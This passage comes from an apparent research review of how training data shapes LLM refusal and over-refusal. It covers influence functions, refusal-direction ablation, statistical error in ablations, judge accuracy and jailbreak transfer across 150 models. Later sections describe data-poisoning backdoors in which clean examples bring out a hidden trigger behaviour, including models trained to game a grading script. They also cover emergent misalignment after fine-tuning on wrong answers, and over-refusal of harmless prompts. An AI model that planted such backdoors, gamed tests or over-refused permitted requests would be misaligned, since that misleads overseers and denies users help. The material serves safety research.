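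Influence functions were not the best way to find the responsible examples, either. Rosser and Lee also mixed 6,000 harmless examples with 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. They used each method to choose 6,000 examples to delete. In this table, a probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations.

| How they chose the examples to delete | Share that were risky advice | Misaligned answers after retraining |
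|---|---|---|
| No deletion | – | 18.7% |
| At random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Influence function (EK-FAC) | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Similarity of activation changes | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| A language model reading each example | 97.3% | 0.0% |

Reading the examples worked much better, but risky financial advice is easy to recognise. Someone searching for the cause of an over-refusal may not know what to look for, and a gradient-based method would be most valuable in that case.

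### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting influential examples

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether influential examples are poor targets or deletion is a poor way to use them. Their main experiments concerned questions with no reliable answer. They then repeated the comparison for safety refusals in OLMo2-7B, an earlier model from the makers of Olmo 3.

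They defined f as the average log-probability of refusals to 300 harmful prompts, and ranked 64,000 fine-tuning examples by influence. From each end of the ranking they took 1,600 examples: those predicted to promote refusal and those predicted to discourage it. They then retrained the model from the start after one of four changes:

- deleting the chosen examples;
- upweighting them, which means doubling their weight in the loss;
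- rewriting their responses as refusals, using a pool of 100 templates;
- rewriting their responses as agreement to comply, using 20 templates.

The prompts and the order of training stayed the same. Each cell below gives two percentages, the score on harmful WildJailbreak prompts and then the score on XSTest. Higher is better for both. The unmodified model scored 79.2 and 51.6.

| Change | Predicted to promote refusal | Predicted to discourage refusal | Random examples |
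|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 78.4 / 47.2 | 78.4 / 51.6 | 76.3 / 60.0 |
| Upweighting | 77.9 / 53.6 | 78.4 / 54.4 | 79.3 / 52.4 |
| Rewriting as refusals | 88.0 / 25.2 | 83.1 / 36.8 | 79.5 / 50.4 |
| Rewriting as compliance | 33.4 / 25.2 | 47.1 / 42.0 | 34.6 / 44.4 |

Influence functions are supposed to predict the effects of deleting or upweighting training examples, but here their predictions failed. Doubling the weight of the examples meant to promote refusal lowered safety slightly instead of raising it, and deleting them lowered it less than deleting random examples did. A likely reason is redundancy, since the Tulu 3 data the team used contains many other safety examples.

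Rewriting responses had much larger effects. The choice of examples clearly mattered when the new responses were refusals, because rewriting random examples in the same way changed almost nothing. When the new responses agreed to comply, rewriting random examples did as much damage on WildJailbreak as rewriting the most influential ones. On HarmBench, the influential examples did more damage: the score fell from 84.1% to 41.6% when they were rewritten, and to 63.1% when random examples were.

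These results don't show that the chosen examples caused the original model's refusals. Rewriting replaces what an example teaches, so a large effect shows that rewriting that example is a good way to teach the model something new. As Luo and colleagues acknowledge, the influence formula makes no prediction about this. An auditor who wants to know where a behaviour came from still needs the result of deleting the examples.

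### Why the XSTest score fell

Each XSTest score corresponds to a whole number of prompts out of 250, the number of safe prompts in the test, so the scores probably give the share of safe prompts that the model answered properly. On that reading, rewriting the most influential examples as refusals cut the number answered properly from 129 to 63. *Refuse without Refusal* found that stock refusals can cause over-refusal by themselves, but rewriting random examples with the same templates only lowered the number to 126.

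Luo and colleagues attribute the over-refusal to their broad target. All 300 prompts in f are harmful, so f rises both when the model gets better at recognising harm and when it refuses more often overall. Suppose training on example A raises the log-probability of refusing both harmful prompts and their benign look-alikes by 0.3, while training on example B raises it by 0.2 for harmful prompts and lowers it by 0.1 for the look-alikes. The broad target ranks A above B, even though only B teaches the intended distinction.

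A better target would subtract the look-alikes:

f(θ) = average log p(refusal | harmful prompt) − average log p(refusal | benign look-alike).

This subtraction gives A a score of 0 and B a score of 0.3. The grammar studies used contrasts of this kind. Sindlinger and colleagues found that ranking by the correct sentence alone was not enough for two of their four constructions. None of these studies applied the subtraction to refusals.

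Two other results make this harder to interpret. Rewriting responses as compliance should have reduced over-refusal, but it also lowered the XSTest score. The templates may be the cause, since one of them, "Absolutely, I am fully ready to comply with your request", expresses agreement but contains no answer. The second result is that the score on harmless WildJailbreak prompts rose from 64.4% to 76.4% after the refusal rewrite. Unless that score measures something other than helpfulness, the over-refusal didn't extend to every kind of harmless prompt.

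### Attribution for preference data

The same formula works for preference training if ℓ is the loss on a pair of responses. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2025) used the formula to investigate why training on the Helpful and Harmless data changed four models in ways the data's designers had not intended. For example, the models' agreement with stereotyped statements rose from under 40% to over 80%, mostly during supervised fine-tuning.

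The team scored each training example with the loss used in the stage under study: the ordinary loss for supervised fine-tuning, the DPO loss for DPO, and the reward model's comparison loss for reinforcement learning. They used the models' responses before and after the stage as the behaviour to explain, then scaled the scores to between −1 and 1. A high score meant the example pushed the model in the direction it moved during that stage.

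There is little evidence that these scores are right. Li and colleagues picked out some examples that looked damaging and found that the scores mostly matched this judgment. In one of these examples, the preferred reply to a question about stealing an identity recommends malware. They suggest deleting high-scoring examples but report no retraining to test this. They also argue that the method is sound because the losses are convex, but the formula needs a loss that is convex in the model's parameters, and a loss that is convex in its outputs generally isn't. For reinforcement learning, the scores describe the reward model, so they apply only indirectly to the language model. Refusal was not among the five behaviours the team measured.

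### Scoring examples by how they shift a summary of the model

An influence score shows how large a training example's effect is, but not why the example has that effect. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) tried to explain why by first summarising a model's refusals in terms people can read.

They began with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's internal activations as a small number of active features, many of which seem to track a recognisable subject. From 12,288 features in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, they kept 75 that differed in average activity between harmful and harmless prompts. They then fitted a ridge regression, a linear model that penalises large weights, to predict refusal from these features:

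W = U⁻¹XᵀY, with U = XᵀX + λI.

Each row of X holds the 75 feature activations for one prompt, Y holds the log-probability that the model begins its reply with "I can't", I is the identity matrix, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each entry of W measures how strongly one feature predicts refusal.

To score a training example, the team took a single training step on it and measured the changes in the features, ΔX, and in the tendency to refuse, ΔY. The weights then change by approximately

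ΔW ≈ U⁻¹(ΔXᵀY + XᵀΔY − ΔU W), where ΔU = ΔXᵀX + XᵀΔX.

An example can therefore alter the summary in two ways, by changing how the model represents prompts or by changing how readily it refuses them. The overall score, the sum of ΔW_j × W_j over the 75 features, is positive if the example pushes the weights further in the direction they already had. Many of the largest weights predict compliance, so a positive score doesn't mean the example teaches refusal.

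A refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog strengthened the link between refusal and a feature for violent scenes, as one would hope, but it also strengthened the link between refusal and a feature for religious and ethnic groups. The example that most strengthened this second link was a refusal to "Identify the reasons why someone cannot speak English", a request with many harmless answers. An auditor could use a list of the examples that most strengthened each link to decide which to read first.

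However, the summary captures only a small part of the model's behaviour. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, it predicted whether the model refused with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common outcome. It beat the baseline by more on a balanced set of harmful prompts, with 63.9% accuracy against 50%. Any effect a training example has on refusal through something outside the 75 features is not counted.

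Habibi and colleagues also retrained the model after removing examples that seemed to affect mainly the wrong features. They fine-tuned it on 200 examples, half of them refusals, and tested it on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The counts below are calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall they report.

| Fine-tuning data | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
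| None | 74 | 4 |
| All 200 examples | 97 | 38 |
| Without examples flagged by a numerical rule | 96 | 36 |
| Without examples that a person judged misdirected | 96 | 28 |

The numerical rule made almost no difference. Human review of the flagged examples helped more, but with 100 harmless prompts and one training run per row, a drop from 38 to 28 refusals could be chance. The team also didn't compare either method with random removal. The filtered sets differed in size and in their balance of refusals and answers, so having fewer refusals in the data could explain the drop. The experiment supports using the scores to guide a human reader, but it doesn't establish that they identify the examples responsible for over-refusal.

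### What a probe can decode and what the model uses

If a model's internals showed which distinction it had learned, an auditor could skip some of this work. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compares two kinds of refusal inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These are wanted refusals of harmful instructions and over-refusals of harmless tasks applied to alarming text, such as analysing the sentiment of "How to kill a person?"

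Maskey and colleagues trained probes to tell harmless requests from harmful ones using the model's activations, and the probes were almost perfectly accurate from the first layer. But the two sets of prompts came from different sources and used different wording, so, as the researchers point out, the probes may have picked up surface differences between the texts. Their accuracy therefore doesn't establish that the model distinguishes harmless requests from harmful ones and refuses the harmless ones anyway.

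Even a probe free of this problem would show only that the information is present in the model. Suppose a model has one internal signal for harm and another for the word "kill", and refuses whenever the second is active. A probe could read harm from the first signal perfectly, but changing that signal would not affect the refusals. To find out what the model uses, researchers have to change its internal activity and see whether its decision changes.

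Maskey and colleagues, too, removed a "refusal direction" from the model's activity as it ran. They calculated this direction by subtracting the average activations for answered harmless prompts from those for refused harmful ones. They also tried a steering method that uses a separate adjustment for each task, such as translation.

| Requests refused | Unmodified | Refusal direction removed | Adjusted by task |
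|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless tasks | 55% | 25% | 0% |
| Harmful instructions | 65% | 20% | 30% |

Removing one direction reduced both kinds of refusal, so over-refusals depend partly on the same internal activity as wanted refusals. But the direction calculated from over-refusals varied from task to task and overlapped only partly with the one from harmful prompts (the cosine similarity was 0.41 at one middle layer; 1 would mean the same direction). Maskey and colleagues conclude that over-refusal needs remedies specific to each task. The last column is consistent with that conclusion, but a strong enough push towards completing a translation might stop a refusal whatever its cause.

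The team found no single component responsible for the over-refusals. They replaced the output of one attention head at a time, a small part of a layer, with its output on a similar prompt that the model had answered. The most effective replacements reversed only 3 of 49 over-refusals.

The experiments don't identify the distinction the model learned, because they never separated harm from the cues that accompany it. Researchers could separate them using two sets of contrast pairs, one in which harm changes while the wording stays nearly fixed, and one in which only one prompt contains the word "kill" while harm stays fixed. They could find the direction in the model's activations that tracks each difference, then alter each direction and count the refusals that change. Repeating the test on two models, one trained with benign look-alikes and one with neutral examples in their place, would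 show whether the look-alikes changed which signal the model relies on.

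## How much of a measured difference comes from the data?

Suppose an auditor removes a group of examples, retrains the model, and finds that its refusal rate on harmless prompts has risen by five percentage points. The removal may explain all or none of that increase, because models trained on the same examples also differ from one another, and the tests that measure refusal add error.

### Other sources of a difference

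The starting model can greatly affect a measured difference. *Refuse without Refusal* used base models in its main experiments because developers don't disclose how they trained the released chat versions, which vary widely. One chat version, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, complied with about 70% of harmful requests.

A mix-up over the starting model can be hard to notice. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the fine-tuning of OLMo 2 1B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI, starting from the weights named in its documentation. The reproduction's refusal rates were within three points of the original's on all seven sets of test prompts. But refusals on individual prompts correlated less between the reproduction and the original (0.81) than between two of the team's own runs (0.93). The team then discovered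 that the institute had started from a different version of the base model.

A number called the seed determines the random order of the training examples. Chang and colleagues ran the preference-training stage three times from one model, changing only the order of the data. The resulting models refused between 29.7% and 37.3% of OR-Bench's hard but harmless prompts. Repeating a run with the same seed still changed some refusal rates by up to 1.6 percentage points, because calculations on graphics processors aren't perfectly repeatable.

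Over-refusal seems to vary more than harmful compliance. In the two-seed comparison by López-Ávila and colleagues, over-refusal differed by up to 8 points and harmful compliance by at most 2.3. They also found that longer training could lower over-refusal and raise harmful compliance, so two runs stopped at different points may differ for that reason alone.

Chat models usually choose each token partly at random, so a model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested four models on 876 harmful prompts, using 20 combinations of seed and temperature (the setting that controls how random the choice is). Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts led to a refusal under some combinations and to partial or full compliance under others. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the verdict from many responses 98.7% of the time when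 the model always chose the most likely token, and 90.3% of the time at a temperature of 1.

The remaining sources are the test prompts, which are only a sample of what users might ask, and the judge, which sometimes mislabels responses.

### The standard error of a difference

If two models each answer n separate prompts and refuse shares p₁ and p₂ of them, the standard error of the difference is

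√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n].

An ablation normally gives both models the same prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends using the differences on individual prompts in this case, which usually gives a smaller error. Let b be the share of prompts that only one model refuses, c the share that only the other refuses, and d = b − c the difference in refusal rates. The standard error is then approximately

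√[(b + c − d²)/n].

Both formulas assume that the prompts are independent, but many test sets reuse templates, and prompts that share a template form a cluster. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives a correction for this. It multiplies the squared standard error by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between results within a cluster. One of Chang and colleagues' test sets has 1,212 prompts built from 91 jailbreak templates, or about 13 per template. With a correlation of 0.2, those prompts would give only as much precision as about 350 independent ones. Several responses to one prompt also form a cluster, and *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, warns that treating them as independent understates the error.

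These formulas describe two particular trained models. To draw a conclusion about the two datasets, the auditor also needs to allow for differences between training runs. If the refusal rate has standard deviation σ across seeds and the auditor trains R models on each dataset, these differences add 2σ²/R to the squared standard error.

### How many prompts and training runs?

Suppose a model trained on all the data refuses 10% of harmless prompts, and a model trained without one group of examples refuses 15%. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. The standard error of the difference must then be at most 5/2.8, or about 1.8 points. The 2.8 is the sum of two values from the normal distribution, 1.96 for the significance level and 0.84 for the 80% chance.

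If each model gets its own prompts, the auditor needs about 680 per model to detect a difference of five percentage points in refusal rates. If both models get the same prompts, and 8% are refused only by the second model and 3% only by the first, about 340 prompts are enough. With XSTest's 250 safe prompts, the auditor would detect this difference about two times in three.

Those numbers don't include the variation between training runs. Suppose the over-refusal rate has a standard deviation of 3 points across seeds. With one run per dataset, the standard error of the difference would be at least 4.2 points however many prompts the auditor used, so a five-point difference could easily be due to chance. The table shows how many runs the auditor needs.

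| Test prompts | Standard error from prompts alone | Runs needed per dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2.1 points | No number is enough |
| 500 | 1.5 points | 18 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 points | 9 |
| 2,000 | 0.7 points | 7 |

The table is slightly pessimistic, because it assumes that averaging over runs does nothing to reduce the error from the prompts.

Pairing the runs by seed can reduce the number needed. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) compared two ways of labelling preference data, training a model on each version with the same five seeds. On a set of prompts called Hard-1K, one version led to 5.11 points less refusal on average, and the five differences had a standard deviation of only 0.34 points. The 95% interval is

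5.11 ± 2.776 × 0.34/√5,

or about 4.7 to 5.5 points. The multiplier is 2.776 instead of 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. Five pairs were plenty here because the difference barely changed from seed to seed, which an auditor can't know without training a few.

With enough comparisons, some will pass a 5% test by chance. Removing four groups of data in turn and running five tests on each resulting model already makes 20 comparisons. *evalci* applies standard corrections across every comparison, including those a researcher might leave out of the write-up.

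### A study of 150 models

Chang and colleagues wanted to know whether a second model, pretrained on the same text and given the same safety training, would fail on the same jailbreaks. They started with 75 models of 1 billion parameters each, which other researchers had pretrained on 25 corpora, three models per corpus. The three models differed in their random initial weights and in the order of the text. The team fine-tuned each model twice on the Tulu 3 data, using a different order each time, to produce 150 models. About 13% of the supervised examples were safety data.

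They then sampled 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 harmful requests wrapped in jailbreaks. For each prompt, they calculated how often each model failed to refuse, and they correlated these failure rates between every pair of models. Rates based on 20 samples are noisy, so even two identical models wouldn't correlate perfectly. To correct for this, they divided each correlation by √(ρ₁ρ₂), where ρ₁ and ρ₂ measure how closely each model's own samples agree.

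The table's third column gives the share of pairs in which the same jailbreak template worked best on both models. The last column shows what share of the prompts that got past one model at least 90% of the time did so on the other model too.

| What the two models share, besides fine-tuning data | Correlation | Same best template | Reliable jailbreaks that carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus and pretraining run | 0.984 | 67% | 75.0% |
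| Corpus only | 0.811 | 27% | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | – | 58.7% |

Models from the same pretraining run failed on nearly the same prompts. Models from separate runs agreed less, and also changing the corpus made little further difference. The correlations followed this order for all 25 corpora. The gap between the top two rows also appeared in models with 150 million and 300 million parameters, and in 1,200 responses that two of the researchers labelled by hand.

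Reusing the pretraining seed didn't recreate the same model, because tiny differences in the calculations grew during training. When the team pretrained one model twice more from its original seed, the new models' results correlated at only 0.844 with the original's and with each other's.

The pattern was different for models' average failure rates. The corpus accounted for 49% of the variance between models, the pretraining run for 32%, and the fine-tuning seed for 19%. These shares are uncertain, with a 95% interval of 12% to 70% for the corpus. They also depend on the judge. The shares above are based on the main judge, WildGuard's refusal label. With Qwen3Guard they were 23%, 49% and 28%, in the same order. On harmless prompts, where a refusal is an over-refusal, they were 12%, 72% and 16%.

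A single model's average failure rate was an imprecise estimate of the average for its corpus, with a standard error of 3.44 points. Averaging three models from separate pretraining runs reduced the standard error to 1.99 points. When the team compared two corpora using one model from each, the order was the reverse of that given by the averages of all six models per corpus in 23.4% of comparisons.

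### What the 150 models mean for an ablation

The corpora in this study are pretraining corpora, and all 150 models had the same safety data, so neither the 49% nor the small drop from 0.811 to 0.779 measures how much safety data matters. The result does suggest that an ablation on one base model may affect individual prompts differently on another. Removing benign look-alikes might make one model refuse a question about killing weeds, while another model pretrained on the same text still answers it and refuses a question about killing time. Auditors should therefore be careful about explaining individual refusals from a single base model, even when the overall rate changes in the same direction in several models.

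A smaller experiment by the same team shows that safety data can have a large effect. The team replaced the 110,800 safety examples in the supervised data with the same number from other public datasets, kept the number of refusals of harmful prompts the same, and fine-tuned three of the base models again. Which jailbreaks worked correlated at only 0.558 between models from the same pretraining run with different safety data. Changing the safety data therefore had a larger effect on which jailbreaks worked than changing the pretraining run, contrary to the team's prediction.

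Most of the change occurred on test prompts from WildJailbreak, where the correlation was 0.390, compared with 0.821 on the jailbreaks that people had written for HarmBench. The original safety data included nearly 50,000 WildJailbreak training examples and the replacement had none, so the change was greatest on prompts similar to those removed.

### Refusals that the fine-tuning data did not create

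The comparison model in an ablation may refuse for reasons unrelated to its fine-tuning data. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work in which base models already refused some harmful instructions, although the base models that Neuwinger and colleagues tested hardly ever did.

Some developers train helpful-only models, which are supposed to comply with every request, for uses such as testing for dangerous capabilities. Researchers who examined five of these models in 2026 found that most complied with almost all harmful requests. However, a helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused, and one of Claude Opus 4.5 did so less. Those refusals could be left over from earlier safety training, but the details of how the models were trained aren't public.

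The same researchers also fine-tuned several base models on harmless mathematics conversations. Some of these models often refused harmful requests, even though the fine-tuning data contained nothing to refuse. The refusals may come from the pretraining text, which may include conversations in which other chatbots refuse.

An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, fine-tuned models on responses without the prompts. The responses included refusals that explained which rule the request broke. These models refused unsafe requests almost as often as models trained on both prompts and responses. They had never seen which prompts led to refusals, so they must have used what they learned in pretraining to match new requests to the rules. The explanations probably helped, because a refusal that mentions counterfeiting also shows what kind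 of request to refuse.

A base model is a poor baseline because it may refuse almost nothing until some harmless fine-tuning teaches it to act as an assistant. A better baseline is the same base model fine-tuned on neutral examples. If that model refuses 60% of harmful requests and adding safety data raises the rate to 95%, the safety data contributed 35 points. If the baseline already refuses 95%, the test can barely detect an effect, and the auditor needs harder prompts. A model trained on the responses alone would also help show how much the model learned from the pairing of prompts with refusals.

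When the starting model already has safety training, fine-tuning on neutral data can instead make the baseline more harmful. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that further fine-tuning substantially increased harmfulness in every case tested, by an amount that depended on the random seed. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across runs on the same data. The baseline therefore also needs several runs.

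### How often is the judge wrong?

The table compares how often automatic methods agreed with people on whether a response was a refusal. The XSTest figures come from *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, and the others come from audits by Chang and colleagues.

| Method | Test prompts | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | XSTest | 90.0% |
| WildGuard | XSTest | 96.3% |
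| WildGuard | Seven sets, harmful and harmless | 88.0% |
| Qwen3Guard | The same seven sets | 89.6% |
| WildGuard | HarmBench's human-written jailbreaks | 84.4% |
| WildGuard | WildJailbreak | 78.2% |

WildGuard was much less accurate on jailbreaks than on XSTest, and most of its errors on jailbreaks were refusals it labelled as failures to refuse. In an audit of 383 responses from the 150 models, people judged that 29.7% failed to refuse, while WildGuard labelled 54.9% as failures. It caught 97.7% of the failures people identified, but people agreed with only 52.8% of its failure labels.

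Errors like these can shrink a real difference. If t is the true failure rate, R the share of failures the judge catches, and F the share of refusals it mistakes for failures, the measured rate is

Rt + F(1 − t).

When R and F are the same for both models, the measured difference equals the true difference multiplied by R − F. In this audit, R was about 0.98 and F about 0.37, so a true difference of five points would appear as about three.

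The judge can also create a measured difference if F differs between the models. Phrase matching is especially prone to this error when an auditor rewrites responses. A model trained on refusals without an apology will tend to refuse without one, so a search for "I'm sorry" will miss many of its refusals and make the model look less cautious than it is.

In Chang and colleagues' experiment with different safety data, correcting for WildGuard's labeling errors could shrink the measured improvement from 24 percentage points to about 5. The failure rate measured with WildGuard fell from 49% to 25% with the new data. To estimate the true rate, an auditor can multiply the measured rate by the share of failure labels that are correct and divide by the share of real failures caught. Using the figures from the audit of all 150 models, the original rate becomes about 26%. A separate audit of the models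 with the new safety data found that 75.9% of WildGuard's failure labels were correct and that it caught 88.8% of the failures, so the new rate becomes about 21%.

That correction may be too large. In the only corpus for which the team audited both versions, 74.8% of the original failure labels were correct. That would give a drop of about 16 points, but this estimate is based on only ten responses. An auditor should have people label a random sample from every version of the model, without knowing which version produced each response. Having them also label responses on which two judges disagree is a good use of their time. When WildGuard and Qwen3Guard agreed, they were right more than 91% of the time, but when they disagreed, WildGuard was right only about 40% of the time.

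### Partial refusals

People also disagree about what counts as a refusal. Two researchers in Chang and colleagues' study independently labelled 1,200 responses to jailbreaks, with a kappa of 0.65. In 152 cases, one chose refusal and the other chose harmless compliance, meaning that the reply went along with the request without giving anything harmful. The same person chose refusal in 145 of these cases, so the disagreement came from a consistent difference in how they separated the two labels.

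The result of an ablation can depend on how an auditor counts partial refusals. Suppose one model fully refuses 10% of harmless prompts and partly refuses another 10%, while a second fully refuses 10% and partly refuses 2%. The models differ by eight points if partial refusals count as refusals, but not at all if they count as answers. Auditors can avoid this problem by reporting full refusals, partial refusals and answers separately, as XSTest does in its own results.

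A limit on response length can hide partial refusals. In the comparison of labelling methods on Hard-1K, 66% of responses under one method and 71% under the other reached the 200-token limit. A judge that sees only the opening of a response can't tell whether the model would have withheld the useful part later, or answered after first refusing.

### Test prompts in the training data

A model may handle a test prompt correctly because it trained on that prompt. Suppose 50 of 250 harmless test prompts also appear in the training data, each with a helpful answer. The model answers those 50 and refuses 20% of the other 200, so its measured over-refusal rate is 16%. In an ablation, a model trained without those 50 examples refuses 20% of all 250 prompts. The examples therefore appear to reduce over-refusal by four points, even though they made no difference on the 200 prompts that weren't in the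 training data.

Chang and colleagues checked for overlap between training and test prompts by looking for shared sequences of eight tokens. They dropped a test prompt if more than half of its tokens fell in sequences that also occurred in a single training prompt, and they searched separately for exact copies of short prompts. These checks removed 194 of about 6,500 test prompts. They then dropped every jailbreak template that had lost a prompt, which removed another 46 prompts.

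The eight-token check wrongly matched some short harmful prompts to harmless ones that shared their wording, and it can't detect paraphrases. It also can't detect new test prompts that follow the same design as the training data, as when FakeHarm overlaps with the ten types of prompt in XSTest.

Overlap between training stages causes a related problem. Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples in the supervised data but left the preference data unchanged. About 4% of its 378,301 pairs used prompts that matched the removed ones, so the models still trained on some of those prompts. The search for leftover examples therefore has to cover every stage of training.

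## Can examples that look right one by one teach the wrong thing together?

An auditor who reads examples one at a time, or runs a classifier over them, removes the bad ones and keeps the rest. This works if each example has an effect of its own, whatever else is in the data. For a dataset D, the assumption is roughly

m(D) ≈ m₀ + Σ e(z),

where m is some measured behaviour, m₀ is its value before training, and e(z) is the effect of example z. If every e(z) is harmless, so is the sum.

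The invented set of six prompts is already a counterexample to this assumption. All six labels are correct, but a model could match them by refusing whenever a prompt contains an alarming word. That set is missing examples, and adding more correct ones can fix it. In some experiments, though, adding correct examples taught the model the wrong thing.

### Clean examples that bring out a hidden behaviour

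A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular feature, the trigger. Attackers can create one by adding "poisoned" examples to the training data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where the poisoned examples had little effect until they were mixed with clean ones, although one would expect clean examples to weaken the effect.

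In their main experiment, they instructed the small open model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then asked it to continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept 5,000 replies that contained only a list of integers, so the data included no German. They also collected lists from the same model without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. They then fine-tuned the original Qwen3-8B on these lists and gave it ordinary prompts, such as "Tell me a short story."

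A model trained on the 5,000 Michael lists alone never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 clean lists, the model answered in German for 72.0% of the questions that mentioned Michael and for none of the others.

The longer training doesn't explain this. Training on the 5,000 lists for the same number of steps gave 0%, and training on 100,000 Michael lists with no clean ones gave at most 4.0%. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate was 0% when all were clean or all were poisoned, and 58.7% when 30% were poisoned. A second set of runs with 30% poisoned gave only 36.7%, so the height of the peak is uncertain.

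The team found the same pattern in three other settings:

- **Bird names.** The poisoned examples answer Michael's request for a bird with names from a book of 1838 that are no longer in use. The clean ones answer other users with names from the same book that people still use. The hidden behaviour is answering unrelated questions like someone from the 19th century.
- **Gaming a test.** The poisoned answers exploit a task's stated grading criterion, under a system prompt that asks the model only to pass the grading script. The clean ones are the model's own answers to similar tasks under an ordinary prompt. The hidden behaviour is giving harmful answers to unrelated questions.
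- **Handwritten digits.** The poisoned images show digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, labelled 7. The clean ones show the same digits without that patch, correctly labelled. The hidden behaviour is classifying a patched 5, 6, 8 or 9 as a 7.

The table shows how often each hidden behaviour appeared. The language model is Qwen3-8B throughout.

| Setting | Poisoned examples alone, trigger present | With clean examples, trigger present | With clean examples, trigger absent |
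|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| Bird names | 8.1% | 71.9% | at most 6.1% |
| Gaming a test | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| Digits | 9.8% | 60.5% | at most 0.3% |

The bird-name figures are probably too high. One of the researchers reread 220 of a second model's responses that the automatic judge had counted as 19th-century, and found a coherent persona in only 55.5% of them. The effect in the test-gaming experiment is much smaller than the others, but it is the most relevant to safety. One of the resulting models advised a user to wait when their niece might have swallowed a button battery.

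### How the contrast teaches the trigger

Clarke and colleagues offer a simple regression model as an explanation. Every Michael list has two features, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the name. Let t be the amount of German that the model attributes to the task and g the amount it attributes to the name, on a scale where 1 reproduces the full effect of the German instruction. Leaving out random noise, training chooses t and g to minimise

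n_p(1 − t − g)² + q·n_c·t² + a·t² + c·g².

The first term is the error on the n_p poisoned lists, which have both features. The second is the error on the n_c clean lists, where the task appears without any German. The number q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The last two terms penalise moving away from the original model. A name is a small part of the input, so attaching a behaviour to it takes a larger change, and c is much bigger than a. The solution for g is

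g = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

Ordinary questions about Michael contain the name but no list of numbers, so only g affects the answers. The table uses 5,000 poisoned lists and the paper's illustrative constants, a = 50 and c = 1,500.

| Clean examples | Match with the poisoned task (q) | German attributed to the name (g) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 0.63 |
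| 100,000 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.03 |

Without clean lists, the simplest solution is to link the German to the task, and ordinary questions don't reveal that link. Clean lists, unlike unrelated data, rule this out because they contain the same task without German, which leaves the name as the cue.

The experiments mostly support this. Removing the names from every example cut the German rate to 0% in all nine settings tested, and so did replacing all the clean lists with general instructions. In the digit experiment, the classifier trained without clean examples labelled 83.5% of *unpatched* digits from 0 to 4 as 7, which shows directly that it had linked the label to those digits instead of the patch.

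However, the regression model predicts that poisoned lists alone will never work, but they do when there are enough of them. A second language model, Gemma-3-4b-it, began to answer Michael in German after training on about 50,000 poisoned lists, and did so every time after 200,000. The researchers also built the poisoned data themselves and tested only two small language models, so the results don't establish how often this happens by accident.

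### Safety data relies on the same contrast

Benign look-alikes work the same way as the clean lists. In the WildJailbreak ablations, the framed harmless examples contradicted the rule "refuse this framing", but harm still separated the two groups.

This mechanism does not favour the feature the designers intended. If the harmful example in every contrast pair is a command and the harmless one is a question, each new pair also strengthens the link between commands and refusal, yet a reader who checks the labels one by one will approve all of them.

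In the German experiment, an auditor who tested the two batches separately would pass both, because training on either one alone gives 0% German. Removing either batch from the full mixture lowers the rate from 72% to 0%, because the behaviour depends on both. An auditor who tried removing only the clean lists would therefore blame them, discard 100,000 sound examples and keep the 5,000 bad ones. The behaviour could then return when more clean lists are added. All of these runs also look normal unless the test questions mention Michael.

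### Narrow training with broad effects

In other cases a reader can see what is wrong with each example but would not guess how broadly training on them changes the model's behavior. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) extended the finding to eight kinds of advice, including health, law and car maintenance. For each kind, the team generated 6,000 questions and three sets of answers: correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong. They then tested the fine-tuned models on 44 prompts, such as a request for ways to get money quickly, and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

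Training GPT-4o on wrong answers made it misaligned in every field, but training it on correct answers did not. Both sets had the same questions, so neither the subject nor fine-tuning itself can explain the difference. In the four fields with detailed results (health, cars, mathematics and science), between 56% and 71% of the model's answers were misaligned after training on wrong answers, compared with about 20% after training on insecure code. Subtly wrong answers, which a reader is more likely to miss, caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

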